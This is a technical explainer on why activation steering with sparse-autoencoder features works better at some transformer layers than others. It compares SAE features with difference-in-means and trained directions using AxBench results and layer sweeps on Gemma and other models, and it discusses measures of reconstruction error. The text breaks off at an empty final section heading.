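# Why steering with sparse-autoencoder features works better at some transformer layers than at others

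## Sparse autoencoders, steering and network depth

Activation steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, an operator adds a fixed vector to its internal activations, which shifts the text towards some topic, tone or behaviour. The vector can come from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that breaks the model's activations into thousands of separate directions, many of which line up with a recognisable concept. A much simpler method is to subtract the mean activation on texts that lack the concept from the mean on texts that contain it. How well a vector works depends on the layer where the operator adds it, and this dependence differs between the two kinds of vector. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AXBENCH*, a benchmark of steering methods, found that the vectors made by averaging beat SAE features, particularly in earlier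 layers.

### The residual stream

A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, works on text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words). It turns each token into a vector, the embedding, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block (the MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Each computes an output from it and adds that output back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. Leaving normalisation aside, *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) gives the update at layer $\ell$ in a form equivalent to

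$$a = \mathrm{Attn}^{(\ell)}(h^{(\ell-1)}), \qquad h^{(\ell)} = h^{(\ell-1)} + a + \mathrm{MLP}^{(\ell)}(h^{(\ell-1)} + a).$$

The residual stream after layer $\ell$ is the embedding plus everything the blocks up to that point have added. Whatever a block adds stays in the sum until a later block subtracts it. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this by responding to a direction and adding its negative to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the vector into a score for every possible next token.

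Reading the stream after layer $\ell$ means copying out $h^{(\ell)}$. To change the stream, we replace that vector with a different one before layer $\ell+1$ starts. The layers up to $\ell$ have already processed that token, and every later layer computes from the altered vector. Earlier layers can affect later ones only through the stream, which *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes as the bottleneck between them.

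A vector added to the residual stream can affect the output in two ways. The stream carries it directly to the unembedding, where it raises the scores of some tokens and lowers those of others. It also changes the inputs to later blocks, which changes their outputs. A vector added after the last layer has only the direct effect.

### How an SAE breaks up an activation

The stream of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that supplies much of the evidence on SAE steering, has 2,304 dimensions. A language model appears to represent far more concepts than that. The usual hypothesis, which Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, survey at length, is that concepts correspond to overlapping directions, and that the overlap does little harm because only a few of them matter on any one token. An SAE attempts to recover those directions. It has two parts,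 an encoder and a decoder:

$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,h + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The encoder takes the dot product of the activation $h$ with each row of $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ and adds a bias. The function $\sigma$ then sets most of the results to zero, leaving a list $f$ with one non-negative number per feature, the feature's activation. The decoder multiplies each number by the matching column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ and adds up the results, plus a bias, to get the reconstruction $\hat{h}$. Column $i$, written $d_i$, is the decoder direction of feature $i$, the vector that the feature contributes when it is active. The smallest dictionaries that Lieberum and colleagues released for Gemma 2 2B have 16,384 features, about seven for every dimension of the stream, and the largest have about a million.

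Training adjusts both matrices to make a loss small:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda\,S(f).$$

The squared term measures the reconstruction error, $S$ penalises the use of many features at once, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of that penalty relative to the error. Early SAEs used the ordinary ReLU function for $\sigma$, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and took the sum of the feature activations (the L1 norm) as $S$. This penalty depends on how strongly a feature is active as well as on whether it is active, so training shrinks the activations and the reconstruction gets worse. The penalty can also be halved without changing the reconstruction, by halving every feature activation and doubling every decoder column. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains that this is why SAE training usually holds the decoder columns at length one. Unit-length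 columns are also convenient for steering, because the operator alone then sets the strength of the push.

Two later designs control sparsity more directly. Rajamanoharan and colleagues proposed the JumpReLU SAE, which learns a separate threshold $\theta$ for each feature, sets values below it to zero and leaves values above it unchanged. Suppose that a feature's pre-activation (the number that goes into $\sigma$) is 3 when its concept is present and 0.4 when it is absent. With a plain ReLU, removing the false 0.4 requires lowering the bias, which also cuts the true 3 to 2.6. JumpReLU with a threshold of 1 removes the 0.4 and keeps the 3. The JumpReLU SAE's penalty $S$ is the number of active features. A count has no useful slope for training to follow, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues estimated how the average loss over many tokens changes with the threshold.

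TopK, which Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) use in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, is cruder. It keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token, sets the rest to zero, and trains on squared error alone. Every token therefore gets the same number of features, whereas JumpReLU lets the number vary.

L0 is the average number of active features per token, so a low L0 means high sparsity. It equals $k$ in a TopK SAE and depends on $\lambda$ in a JumpReLU SAE. Lieberum and colleagues therefore released several JumpReLU SAEs for each layer, each with a different L0.

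An SAE has two vectors for each feature, an encoder row that detects the concept and a decoder column that writes it into the activation. Lieberum and colleagues start training with the two equal and then let them diverge. Wu and colleagues accordingly use the encoder row to test whether a text contains a concept and the decoder column to steer. The standard loss trains the decoder column to help reconstruct the activation at one layer and does not measure its effect on the model's output. A feature can therefore be excellent for reconstruction but poor for controlling the output. A few of the SAEs in Google's newer suite, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), get a short final phase of training that does take the model's predictions into account.

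### A separate dictionary at every layer

*Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (Balcells, Lerner and colleagues, 2024) describes SAEs as "typically defined independently per layer". The first Gemma Scope release has more than 400 SAEs, covering three sites in every layer of two models, or over 2,000 counting versions at different sparsity levels. Because each layer's dictionary is independent, feature 500 at layer 10 and feature 500 at layer 20 have only their number in common.

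This affects every comparison across depth, because moving an SAE steering experiment from layer 10 to layer 20 also means switching to a different SAE, with its own L0, reconstruction error and decomposition of the activations. Shi and colleagues note that when a direction persists in the residual stream through many layers, each layer's dictionary has to learn it separately. The dictionaries may not all learn it equally well. When McDougall and colleagues tried to build a multi-layer model by joining single-layer dictionaries, they found that features from different layers represented more or less the same concept.

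Gemma Scope 2 includes crosscoders, which are trained on four layers spaced through each model and have features that can write to several layers at once. Most published steering results, however, use SAEs trained separately for each layer. Gemma Scope 2 also makes it easier to compare ordinary SAEs at similar sparsity, because its training penalty can pull L0, the average number of active features per token, towards a chosen target. It offers SAEs with L0 targets of 10 and 100 at every layer.

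### Steering by addition

The operation itself is one line:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha w.$$

Here $w$ is a direction of length one and $\alpha$ is the steering strength. *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) describes a typical set-up, with the addition made after a chosen layer at every token position, in the prompt and in the newly generated text alike. To steer with an SAE feature, set $w = d_i$. The encoder plays no part in this, and neither does the reconstruction: the model keeps its own activation and receives one extra vector on top. (A variant called clamping sets the feature's activation to a fixed value instead of adding a fixed amount. Wu and colleagues use addition for their main results.)

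The averaged direction goes by the name difference-in-means, or DiffMean. With $H^+$ the set of activations from texts that contain the concept and $H^-$ the set from texts that do not,

$$w_{\mathrm{DiffMean}} = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h \in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h \in H^-} h,$$

which Wu and colleagues then rescale to length one. They used 144 example texts per concept, half with it and half without. DiffMean needs someone to name the concept in advance and supply labelled examples. An SAE needs neither, but someone must afterwards find the right feature among thousands.

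A vector computed from labelled examples also reflects any other differences between the two sets. In AxBench, GPT-4o mini wrote the texts that contain the concept, while the model to be steered wrote those without it, so a DiffMean vector may capture some of the difference in style between the two models as well as the concept.

### Two directions for one concept

In a toy example, the residual stream has only two dimensions. The horizontal axis represents legal content and the vertical axis represents formal tone. A text scores 4 on an axis if it has that property and 0 if it doesn't. To find a "law" direction, an experimenter collects four legal texts and four non-legal ones. The legal texts are all formal, so their activations are all (4, 4). The non-legal texts are one formal letter at (0, 4) and three casual notes at (0, 0).

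The means are (4, 4) and (0, 1). Their difference is (4, 3), and at length one the DiffMean direction is (0.8, 0.6).

An SAE trains on general text, which also includes informal discussions of law at (4, 0). A dictionary of two features with decoder directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) reconstructs all of these activations exactly. Its law feature is (1, 0), about 37 degrees from the DiffMean direction. Steering a casual note with strength 5 moves it to (4, 3) along the DiffMean direction and to (5, 0) along the decoder direction.

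DiffMean picks up formality along with law, which is a drawback if the operator wants only law. But the formality may help if a judge rates how legal the output sounds.

The decoder direction may also mix law with formality. If the SAE has a third feature, the sparsity penalty favours pointing it along (0.71, 0.71), because that feature alone can then reconstruct a formal legal text that would otherwise need both of the others. A person might then label two features "law", one active on informal legal talk and the other on formal legal prose. Steering with the second adds as much formality as law.

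### What changes with the layer

For a given model and concept, we can steer at each layer with the decoder direction of the SAE feature that best represents the concept, then score the resulting text. The question is why this score, and the gap between it and DiffMean's score, depend on the layer. Changing the layer changes the SAE's dictionary, the computation that remains after the intervention, and the concepts that the features represent. Any one of these could by itself produce a difference across layers.

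In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers numbered from 0, a vector added after layer 10 passes through 15 more layers before the unembedding, and one added after layer 20 passes through five. Later layers can build on the added vector or cancel it, and there is more opportunity for both when more layers remain.

The concepts that features represent also change with depth. In *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) describe early features as mostly low-level, such as words that start with certain letters, and later ones as more abstract. Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs near the end of the network but before the last layers, to avoid those "specialized for next-token predictions". Some features persist across many layers. Balcells and colleagues followed one for panic through the first six layers of GPT-2 small,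 an older 12-layer model, with a correlation of at least 0.96 from each layer to the next. But more than half of the features appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80 percent in the later layers.

Laptev and colleagues report nearly the opposite trend for Gemma 2 2B, where fewer new features arise after layer 18 and most carry over from the layer before. The two studies used different models and different tests for whether a feature survives. Balcells and colleagues counted a feature as surviving only if its activations correlated at 0.95 or more with those of some feature in the next layer. Laptev and colleagues looked for the nearest decoder direction and checked whether the two features were active together. A feature that narrows slightly from one layer to the next could fail the stricter correlation test but pass the looser one, so the 80 percent figure probably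 overstates the turnover.

A feature might also seem to vanish because the next SAE fails to capture its direction, even though the direction is still in the residual stream. Balcells and colleagues looked for the lost directions in the next SAE's reconstruction error and found no sign of them. In that model, at least, the activations themselves seem to change.

Comparing an SAE feature with DiffMean at the same layer partly controls for depth. Both vectors enter the residual stream at the same point and pass through the same later layers, so anything that weakens all steering at that depth should affect both. The control is only partial because the later layers may process the two directions differently, and because DiffMean, like the SAE feature, is a different vector at each layer.

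A cleaner test is to vary the steering vector and the layer separately. *Key Path Identification for Resolving Knowledge Conflicts via SAE-based Steering* (2026) reports one such case, for a feature from layer 28 of Gemma 2 9B, which has 42 layers. The most similar features in other layers' dictionaries tended to steer more weakly the further they were from layer 28. But the original feature's decoder direction steered about as strongly when added at earlier layers as it did at layer 28. For that feature, steering with earlier layers' features was weaker because of the directions in those layers' dictionaries, and where the vector was added made little difference.

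## How steering with SAE features compares with simple directions at different depths

That result concerns one feature in one model. AxBench covers 500 concepts at each of layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B, using the instruction-tuned version of both models. The claim that DiffMean outperforms SAE features mainly in earlier layers is based on these four layers.

### How AxBench scores a method

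The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a public website that lists SAE features with short descriptions, mostly written by language models. For each of the four layers, Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions from the list for that layer's SAE. A typical description is "References to rental services and associated equipment". Every concept therefore has a matching SAE feature to steer with, and DiffMean's labelled texts come from the same description.

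Wu and colleagues tested each vector by having the steered model answer ten requests from Alpaca-Eval, a collection of ordinary user instructions, in up to 128 tokens each. The model answered every request at 14 steering strengths, from 0.2 to 5 times a maximum activation for the concept. They used five of the requests to choose the best strength for each concept and the other five to score the method. Each published score is based on about 2,500 answers.

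GPT-4o mini acts as the judge. It gives each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three scales: how well the answer incorporates the concept ($s_c$), how closely it relates to the instruction ($s_i$) and how fluent it is ($s_f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

$$s = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{s_c} + \dfrac{1}{s_i} + \dfrac{1}{s_f}},$$

or zero if any of the three is zero. A fluent and relevant answer that leaves out the concept scores zero. So does an answer that repeats the concept's keyword over and over and ignores the request. An answer that gets at least 1 on every scale has an overall score between 1 and 2, so the averages translate roughly into pass rates. An average of 0.14 means that between 7 and 14 percent of the answers passed on all three scales.

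### The scores at four layers

The table covers six of the methods that Wu and colleagues tested. Prompting has a language model write an instruction to include the concept and puts it in front of the request, without using a vector. ReFT-r1, Wu and colleagues' own method, trains one direction per concept. SAE-A uses the SAE feature that best separates the labelled texts, rather than the one whose description matches the concept. LAT (linear artificial tomography) pairs up activations at random, subtracts one from the other in each pair, and takes the direction along which these differences vary most. A method's win rate is the share of concepts on which it beats the SAE feature, with a tie counting as half a win.

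| | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.698 | 0.731 | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.633 | 0.509 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| DiffMean | 0.297 | 0.178 | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE | 0.177 | 0.151 | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE-A | 0.166 | 0.132 | 0.186 | 0.143 |
| LAT | 0.117 | 0.130 | 0.127 | 0.134 |
| DiffMean minus SAE | 0.120 | 0.027 | 0.131 | 0.018 |
| Win rate, DiffMean | 63.2% | 55.2% | 64.3% | 52.2% |
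| Win rate, ReFT-r1 | 85.2% | 82.3% | 83.6% | 76.0% |

In both models, DiffMean's lead over SAE features nearly disappears at the later layer, shrinking from 0.120 to 0.027 in the 2B model and from 0.131 to 0.018 in the 9B model. The gap narrows because DiffMean's score drops sharply, by 0.119 (40 percent) in the 2B model and 0.164 (51 percent) in the 9B model. SAE features also score lower at the later layer, but only by 0.026 and 0.051. An explanation of the AxBench pattern therefore has to cover why DiffMean's averaged directions lose so much between these layers, at least as much as why SAE features do badly.

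Both methods score lower at the later layer, but a proportional decline explains only part of why the gap between them narrows. At the earlier layer, an SAE feature scores about 60 percent as high as DiffMean in both models. If that ratio had held at the later layer, the gaps there would have been 0.072 and 0.064, larger than the observed gaps.

The win rates have the same shape. DiffMean beats the SAE feature on nearly two thirds of concepts at the earlier layers, and at layer 31 of the 9B model its 52.2 percent is close to a coin toss. (In their text, Wu and colleagues give average win rates of 61.6 percent for DiffMean and 88.0 percent for ReFT-r1. The four layers in their own table average 58.7 and 81.8 percent, and those are the figures to use.)

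The later scores are also close to what a poor direction gets. At layer 20 of the 9B model, LAT's direction is hardly better than chance at telling texts with the concept from texts without it, yet steering with it scores 0.127. Some of the concepts are very general ("Statements about the nature and condition of entities" is one), so an answer may satisfy the judge even if the vector has little effect. At layer 31, LAT scores 0.134, the SAE feature 0.140 and DiffMean 0.158. DiffMean and SAE features score about the same at that depth because neither has much effect, and the gap of 0.018 between them comes to a few dozen successful answers at most out of 2,500.

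SAE features score near this level at all four layers, so AxBench is poorly suited to measuring how SAE steering changes with depth. The decline from 0.177 to 0.151 in the 2B model is small and depends on the steering method. When Wu and colleagues clamped the feature's activation instead of adding its decoder direction, the scores were lower on average but almost the same at both layers: 0.063 and 0.061 in the 2B model, 0.126 and 0.120 in the 9B model. Choosing the feature with labelled examples, as SAE-A does, changes the score by no more than 0.019 at any layer and does not remove the decline.

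### A trained direction still works at the later layers

ReFT-r1 shows that a single vector can still steer effectively as late in the network as layers 20 and 31, so the low scores there need another explanation. Like DiffMean and the SAE feature, ReFT-r1 is one direction of length one, added at the same layer in the same way. The three differ in how Wu and colleagues find the direction.

They train a vector $w$ for each concept. During training, every token in a text gets a detection score, $\mathrm{ReLU}(h_j \cdot w)$, which is large when the activation $h_j$ points along $w$. The average of the $k$ largest scores sets how much of $w$ to add at every position:

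$$h_i \leftarrow h_i + \Big(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \mathrm{ReLU}(h_j \cdot w)\Big)\, w.$$

Training then adjusts $w$ so that the model, with this addition, assigns high probability to responses that contain the concept. A penalty lowers the detection scores of all the other tokens. The gradient passes back through the rest of the network, so training optimizes the vector directly for its effect on the output, unlike DiffMean or an ordinary SAE.

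ReFT-r1 scores 0.509 at layer 20 of the 2B model and 0.401 at layer 31 of the 9B model, 2.5 to 3 times DiffMean's scores. Good steering directions therefore exist at those layers, but neither averaging nor the SAE finds them. Even so, ReFT-r1, whose direction is trained for steering, scores 20 percent lower at the later layer than at the earlier one in the 2B model, and 36 percent lower in the 9B model.

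DiffMean steers worse at the later layer even though its direction still detects the concept well. Wu and colleagues also used each direction as a detector and measured how often a text with the concept scores higher than a text without it (the AUROC, for which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). In the 2B model, DiffMean's AUROC is 0.948 at layer 10 and 0.946 at layer 20, but its steering score is 40 percent lower at layer 20. In the 9B model, its AUROC drops from 0.955 to 0.921 at the later layer, while its steering score halves.

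### A rerun with the opposite result

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, repeated the SAE part of AxBench on Gemma 2 9B, with the same concepts and the same two layers. They mainly studied a filter that discards features with little effect on the output, but they also report results without it. Those unfiltered results should match AxBench, but SAE steering scored 0.293 at layer 20 and 0.387 at layer 31, against 0.191 and 0.140 in AxBench. Both scores are higher, and layer 31 did better than layer 20, the reverse of AxBench.

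Arad and colleagues suggest two reasons for the higher scores. They had to sample their own instructions because Wu and colleagues had not released theirs, and a language-model judge's ratings may be unstable. They also used a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The two set-ups differ in several other ways, some of which could matter more.

One reason for the increase is the way the scores are averaged. Suppose one answer scores 2 for the concept, 0 for relevance and 2 for fluency, and another scores 0, 2 and 2. Wu and colleagues take the harmonic mean for each answer separately, so both get zero. Arad and colleagues first average each scale over a concept's five test answers. For these two answers, that gives 1, 1 and 2, with a harmonic mean of 1.2. Averaging first can never lower a score and often raises it, so part of the increase comes from the scoring rather than the steering. It could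 also affect how the layers rank, if layer 31 more often produces this mix of answers that miss the concept and answers that lack relevance.

Arad and colleagues also intervene differently from AxBench. They pass the activation through the SAE, raise the chosen feature, and replace the original activation with the decoder's output. This removes whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, which AxBench's simple addition leaves intact. They tried strengths of up to 100, while AxBench stopped at 5, although the units are not quite the same. They also chose the strength by a different rule, which favours fluent answers that contain many of the tokens the decoder direction promotes most. If decoder directions act on the output more directly at later layers, that rule would help layer 31.

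No one has isolated these differences one at a time, so we can't tell which of them reversed the order. The rerun still undermines any claim that SAE steering in Gemma 2 9B gets worse between layers 20 and 31. The order also changes within Arad and colleagues' own results, where layer 20 is ahead again under their strictest filter.

The rerun also doesn't show how far DiffMean leads or trails SAE steering under the new conditions, because Arad and colleagues copied DiffMean's scores from AxBench instead of rerunning it. Their table lists 0.387 for unfiltered SAE steering at layer 31 and 0.158 for DiffMean. But the SAE's score rose from 0.140 to 0.387 with the change of set-up, and DiffMean's might have risen too.

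### Layer sweeps on other behaviours

Finding where steering works best requires testing the same method at many layers, not just two per model. A few studies have done this for particular behaviours.

*Towards LLM Guardrails via Sparse Representation Steering* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested two ways of making Gemma 2 2B refuse harmful requests more often. The first adds an ordinary steering vector, the average difference between the activations of paired prompts, as in DiffMean. The second uses the same pairs but changes many SAE features at once. It raises the features that are active only on the prompts with the desired attribute, switches off those active only on the opposite prompts, and decodes the result back into the residual stream. The researchers built both kinds of vector separately for each layer, and both worked best at around layers 8 to 13 of the model's 26.

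The sparse method had the higher refusal rate at most layers, so DiffMean's advantage in AxBench does not extend to every use of an SAE. But there was little room for improvement, because the model already refused 94 percent of the 200 harmful requests in the main experiment without steering. At layer 10 the averaged vector raised this to 99 percent and the sparse method to 100 percent, a difference of two requests. A sweep on this task can show where steering does damage or stops working, but it is weak evidence of which method is stronger near the peak.

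A second result for Gemma 2 2B also found the best layer to be nearby. In *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?*, Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) steered for corrigibility, meaning the willingness to accept correction, and found layer 14 the most effective. Their vector was an ordinary difference of means, computed from 340 pairs of answers to multiple-choice questions. They later analysed it with an SAE, but the layer result is evidence only about steering with simple directions.

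In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern when they steered how Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer model from Alibaba, reasons through a problem. They tested five strategies, including backtracking from a mistake and checking an answer by a second method. Judge models compared the steered continuation with an unsteered one to determine whether it showed the strategy more clearly. SAE features from shallow layers steered poorly, but those from beyond layer 20 steered well, with a fairly stable success rate through the last layer.

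Part of this may come from how Fang and colleagues selected features. They multiplied each decoder direction by the unembedding matrix to see which tokens it promotes directly, and kept only features whose top ten tokens included at least two keywords for the strategy. Such features were rare at layers 0, 3, 7 and 11 and common from layer 23 on. This filter would have excluded a layer-3 feature that triggers backtracking through later computation without directly promoting any keyword, so nobody would have tested it. The sweep therefore shows that features that directly promote the right words occur mostly in late layers, but it is weaker evidence that no early feature can steer reasoning.

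Fang and colleagues' main experiments used SAEs from the last layer, where SAE features beat vectors made by contrasting labelled reasoning steps. Averaged over two models and the five strategies, the SAE features succeeded in 76 percent of cases on competition mathematics, compared with 62 percent for the contrast vectors, and in 87 percent compared with 72 percent on science questions. AxBench found the reverse ranking, but Fang and colleagues' comparison favoured the SAE features. They tested the many features that passed the keyword test on a validation set of 50 responses and picked each one for its measured success, whereas contrasting labelled steps gives only one vector.

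Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas (2026), in *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features*, conclude that middle layers work best for steering attention queries, the vectors that determine which positions an attention head reads from. They trained SAEs on these queries and moved the sparse features step by step towards the average for examples of the target behaviour. Their main experiments use only one middle layer per model (layer 17 in Qwen3-4B and layer 15 in both Phi-3-mini and Llama 3.1 8B), so they can show that steering at a middle layer works but not that it works better than at other layers.

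Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas compared sparse and ordinary steering at a fixed depth. In one task, the model had to plan the safest path through a grid with walls. In Qwen3-4B, steering with a residual-stream vector made by averaging succeeded 4.2 percent of the time, and optimising the sparse query features succeeded 15.2 percent of the time. Running the same optimisation directly on the queries, without an SAE, succeeded 14.8 percent of the time, so nearly all of the improvement came from where and how they intervened rather than from the SAE.

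### How far the layers are comparable

AxBench's "earlier" layers are really middle layers. By the end of layer 10, a token has passed through 11 of the 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, or 42 percent. By the end of layer 20 in the 9B model, it has passed through half of the 42. The later layers in AxBench lie at 81 and 76 percent, so it has no data on the first third of either network. In the 2B model, layer 10 falls inside the range where He and colleagues found refusal steering strongest, and layer 20 lies well past it. DiffMean's decline between these two layers is consistent with a peak in the middle, but does not establish a trend from the first layer to the last.

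AxBench also uses different concepts at each layer, because each list comes from that layer's own SAE. If the concepts from layer 20 were harder to work into an answer, every method would do worse there even if depth had no effect. Prompting doesn't involve a layer, so its scores provide a check. From the earlier list to the later one, its score rises slightly for the 2B model, from 0.698 to 0.731, and hardly changes for the 9B model, from 1.075 to 1.072. The later concepts are therefore no harder to express on request. They could still be harder to capture in a single direction, but difficulty in expressing them doesn't explain why DiffMean loses 40 to 50 percent.

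Prompting cannot rule out that the descriptions fit the features better at one layer than at another. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that automatic descriptions tend to focus on single tokens and miss higher-level abstractions, and that this explains some of the SAE's poor performance. A wrong description hurts SAE steering because the operator uses a feature that does something else. It doesn't hurt DiffMean, which learns from texts that match the description, regardless of what the feature does. So the gap between the two methods at any layer reflects both the quality of the SAE's directions and the accuracy of their descriptions.

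The 2B tests also have a mismatch, because Wu and colleagues had no SAEs for the instruction-tuned model and used ones trained on the base model, the version before instruction tuning. These SAEs may fit the instruction-tuned model's activations imperfectly, and perhaps worse at some layers than at others. The 9B tests used SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned model and show the same pattern, with an even larger drop for DiffMean, so the mismatch is not needed to explain the pattern. It does make the absolute SAE scores hard to compare between the two models, as does the difference in dictionary size, which is about 16,000 features for 2B and 131,000 for 9B.

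The behaviours differ more than the models do. In AxBench, the model has to mention something unrelated to the request and still answer it. Refusing a harmful request is a single decision, which a well-trained chat model is already inclined to make. A reasoning strategy unfolds over hundreds of tokens and has recognisable opening words. We have no reason to expect one layer to be best for all of these. Even so, He and colleagues found that sparse features steer poorly in shallow layers, and Fang and colleagues found the same with different models and tasks. Their agreement is some evidence of a general pattern, though the keyword test weakens Fang and colleagues' result.

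The best-supported finding is that simple directions in Gemma 2 work better in the middle of the network than late in it. This holds for DiffMean in both model sizes and, more weakly, for ReFT-r1, and the refusal and corrigibility results for the 2B model are consistent with it. DiffMean's lead over SAE features in the middle layers is also fairly well supported within AxBench, where it holds in two models with 500 concepts each. That lead is over single features chosen by their descriptions, and it disappeared when He and colleagues used labelled examples to combine many features.

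It is still unclear whether SAE features, considered on their own, steer better or worse at deeper layers. From layer 20 to layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B, their score falls by 27 percent in Wu and colleagues' experiment but rises by 32 percent in the unfiltered rerun.

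## Reconstruction error across layers

No SAE reconstructs activations exactly, and the size of the reconstruction error is the usual measure of an SAE's quality. Steering might therefore work better at some layers simply because SAEs reconstruct those layers more accurately. Whether this explanation holds depends partly on how researchers measure the error, and even more on how they change the activation when they steer.

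### Two measures of the error

On a single token the error is a vector, $e = h - \hat{h}$. Its length is a poor basis for comparing layers because, as Lieberum and colleagues point out, the activations themselves can differ in length by orders of magnitude between layers and sites. They therefore report a ratio, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU):

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}.$$

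Here $\bar{h}$ is the mean activation over the dataset. The denominator is the squared error of an SAE that always outputs this mean. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than that constant.

FVU weights errors in all directions equally, whether or not the rest of the network uses those directions. The splicing loss measures how much worse the model predicts the next token in ordinary text when we replace $h$ with $\hat{h}$ at one layer. Lieberum and colleagues call this the delta LM loss and use it as their main measure. This loss depends on the layers after the SAE as well as on the SAE, so it could change with depth even if every layer's SAE were equally accurate.

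FVU and splicing loss do not always agree. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues found roughly the same FVU for SAEs trained on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, but consistently higher splicing loss for those trained on the residual stream. They suggest that each block contributes only a small fraction of the stream, so even a large error in one block's output is a small error in the stream, whereas an error in the stream itself affects everything downstream. This ranking of sites may not hold for other models. In *Llama Scope*, a suite of 256 SAEs for the 32-layer Llama 3.1 8B, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) found that residual-stream SAEs generally did best on both splicing loss and reconstruction.

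Lieberum and colleagues also found that splicing loss and FVU diverged when they applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to its instruction-tuned version. The splicing loss was almost as low as for SAEs trained on the tuned model, but the gap in FVU was larger. They tentatively suggest that tuning adds some chat-specific features, which account for variance but matter little for predicting the next token. On users' prompts, splicing in a base-model SAE sometimes lowered the loss. Chat training doesn't teach a model to predict what users write, so the disturbance from splicing can improve those predictions by accident.

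SAE errors appear to be no more harmful than realistic changes of the same size, though earlier evidence suggested otherwise. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) recounts the dispute. Wes Gurnee found that substituting the SAE's reconstruction for the original activation raised the loss more than a random change of the same length did. Later experiments replaced the random change with one along the difference between two real activations, and the excess disappeared. The random change was too weak a comparison because most random directions affect a network less than the directions in which its activations actually vary.

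### Why published profiles don't line up

He, Shu and colleagues report "explained variance" instead of FVU, and define it without subtracting the mean:

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\lVert h \rVert^2}.$$

An SAE that outputs only the mean activation $\bar{h}$ captures no differences between tokens. Its mean squared error is the variance $V = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2$, so its FVU is 1. The uncentred definition of explained variance divides this error by the average squared length of the activations, which is $\lVert \bar{h} \rVert^2 + V$. If $\lVert \bar{h} \rVert^2 = 9V$, the same SAE has an explained variance of $1 - V/10V = 0.9$.

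With averages taken above and below the line, the two measures are related by

$$\mathrm{EV} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{FVU}}{1 + \lVert \bar{h} \rVert^2 / V}.$$

An SAE with an FVU of 0.2 has an uncentred explained variance of 0.90 at a layer where the squared mean of the activations equals their variance, and 0.98 at a layer where it is nine times the variance. Uncentred explained variance can therefore rise or fall across layers because the mean changes, even when the SAEs reconstruct the differences between tokens equally well.

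Papers use the term "explained variance" for different measures. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026), which covers sparse replacements for the attention and MLP blocks of a chess network, also reports explained variance, but subtracts the mean when computing it. Each replacement has an average error below 0.3 of the average length of the output it replaces and explains more than 60 percent of the variance. A replacement near both limits would score about 0.91 (1 − 0.3²) on the uncentred measure and 0.6 on the centred one.

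FVU has variants too. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) defines it as the variance of the error divided by the variance of the activations. If a reconstruction is off by the same vector on every token, the error has no variance, so this version gives a perfect score of 0. Lieberum and colleagues' version would count the full offset.

A large mean can also affect training. Lieberum and colleagues rescale each layer's activations so that their average squared length is 1. If a layer's squared mean is nine times its variance, the variance after rescaling is only 0.1, so an SAE can reduce its squared error by at most 0.1 by modelling differences between tokens. At a layer with a mean of zero, it can reduce the error by up to 1. Relative to the possible reduction, the same sparsity penalty $\lambda$ is therefore ten times as large at the layer with the large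 mean, and training there will tend to settle on fewer active features and a higher FVU. A fair comparison across layers has to hold L0 fixed, since equal values of $\lambda$ do not guarantee equal sparsity.

Reconstruction error also depends on the test text. Lieberum and colleagues found that the error is close to zero on the first few tokens of a passage and then rises to a plateau. In their tests, splicing did the least harm on mathematics problems and the most on the multilingual proceedings of the European Parliament, probably because the SAEs had been trained mainly on English. He, Shu and colleagues trained SAEs on passages of 1,024 tokens and found that the error was 12 percent higher towards the end of passages eight times as long.

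### How the error changes with depth

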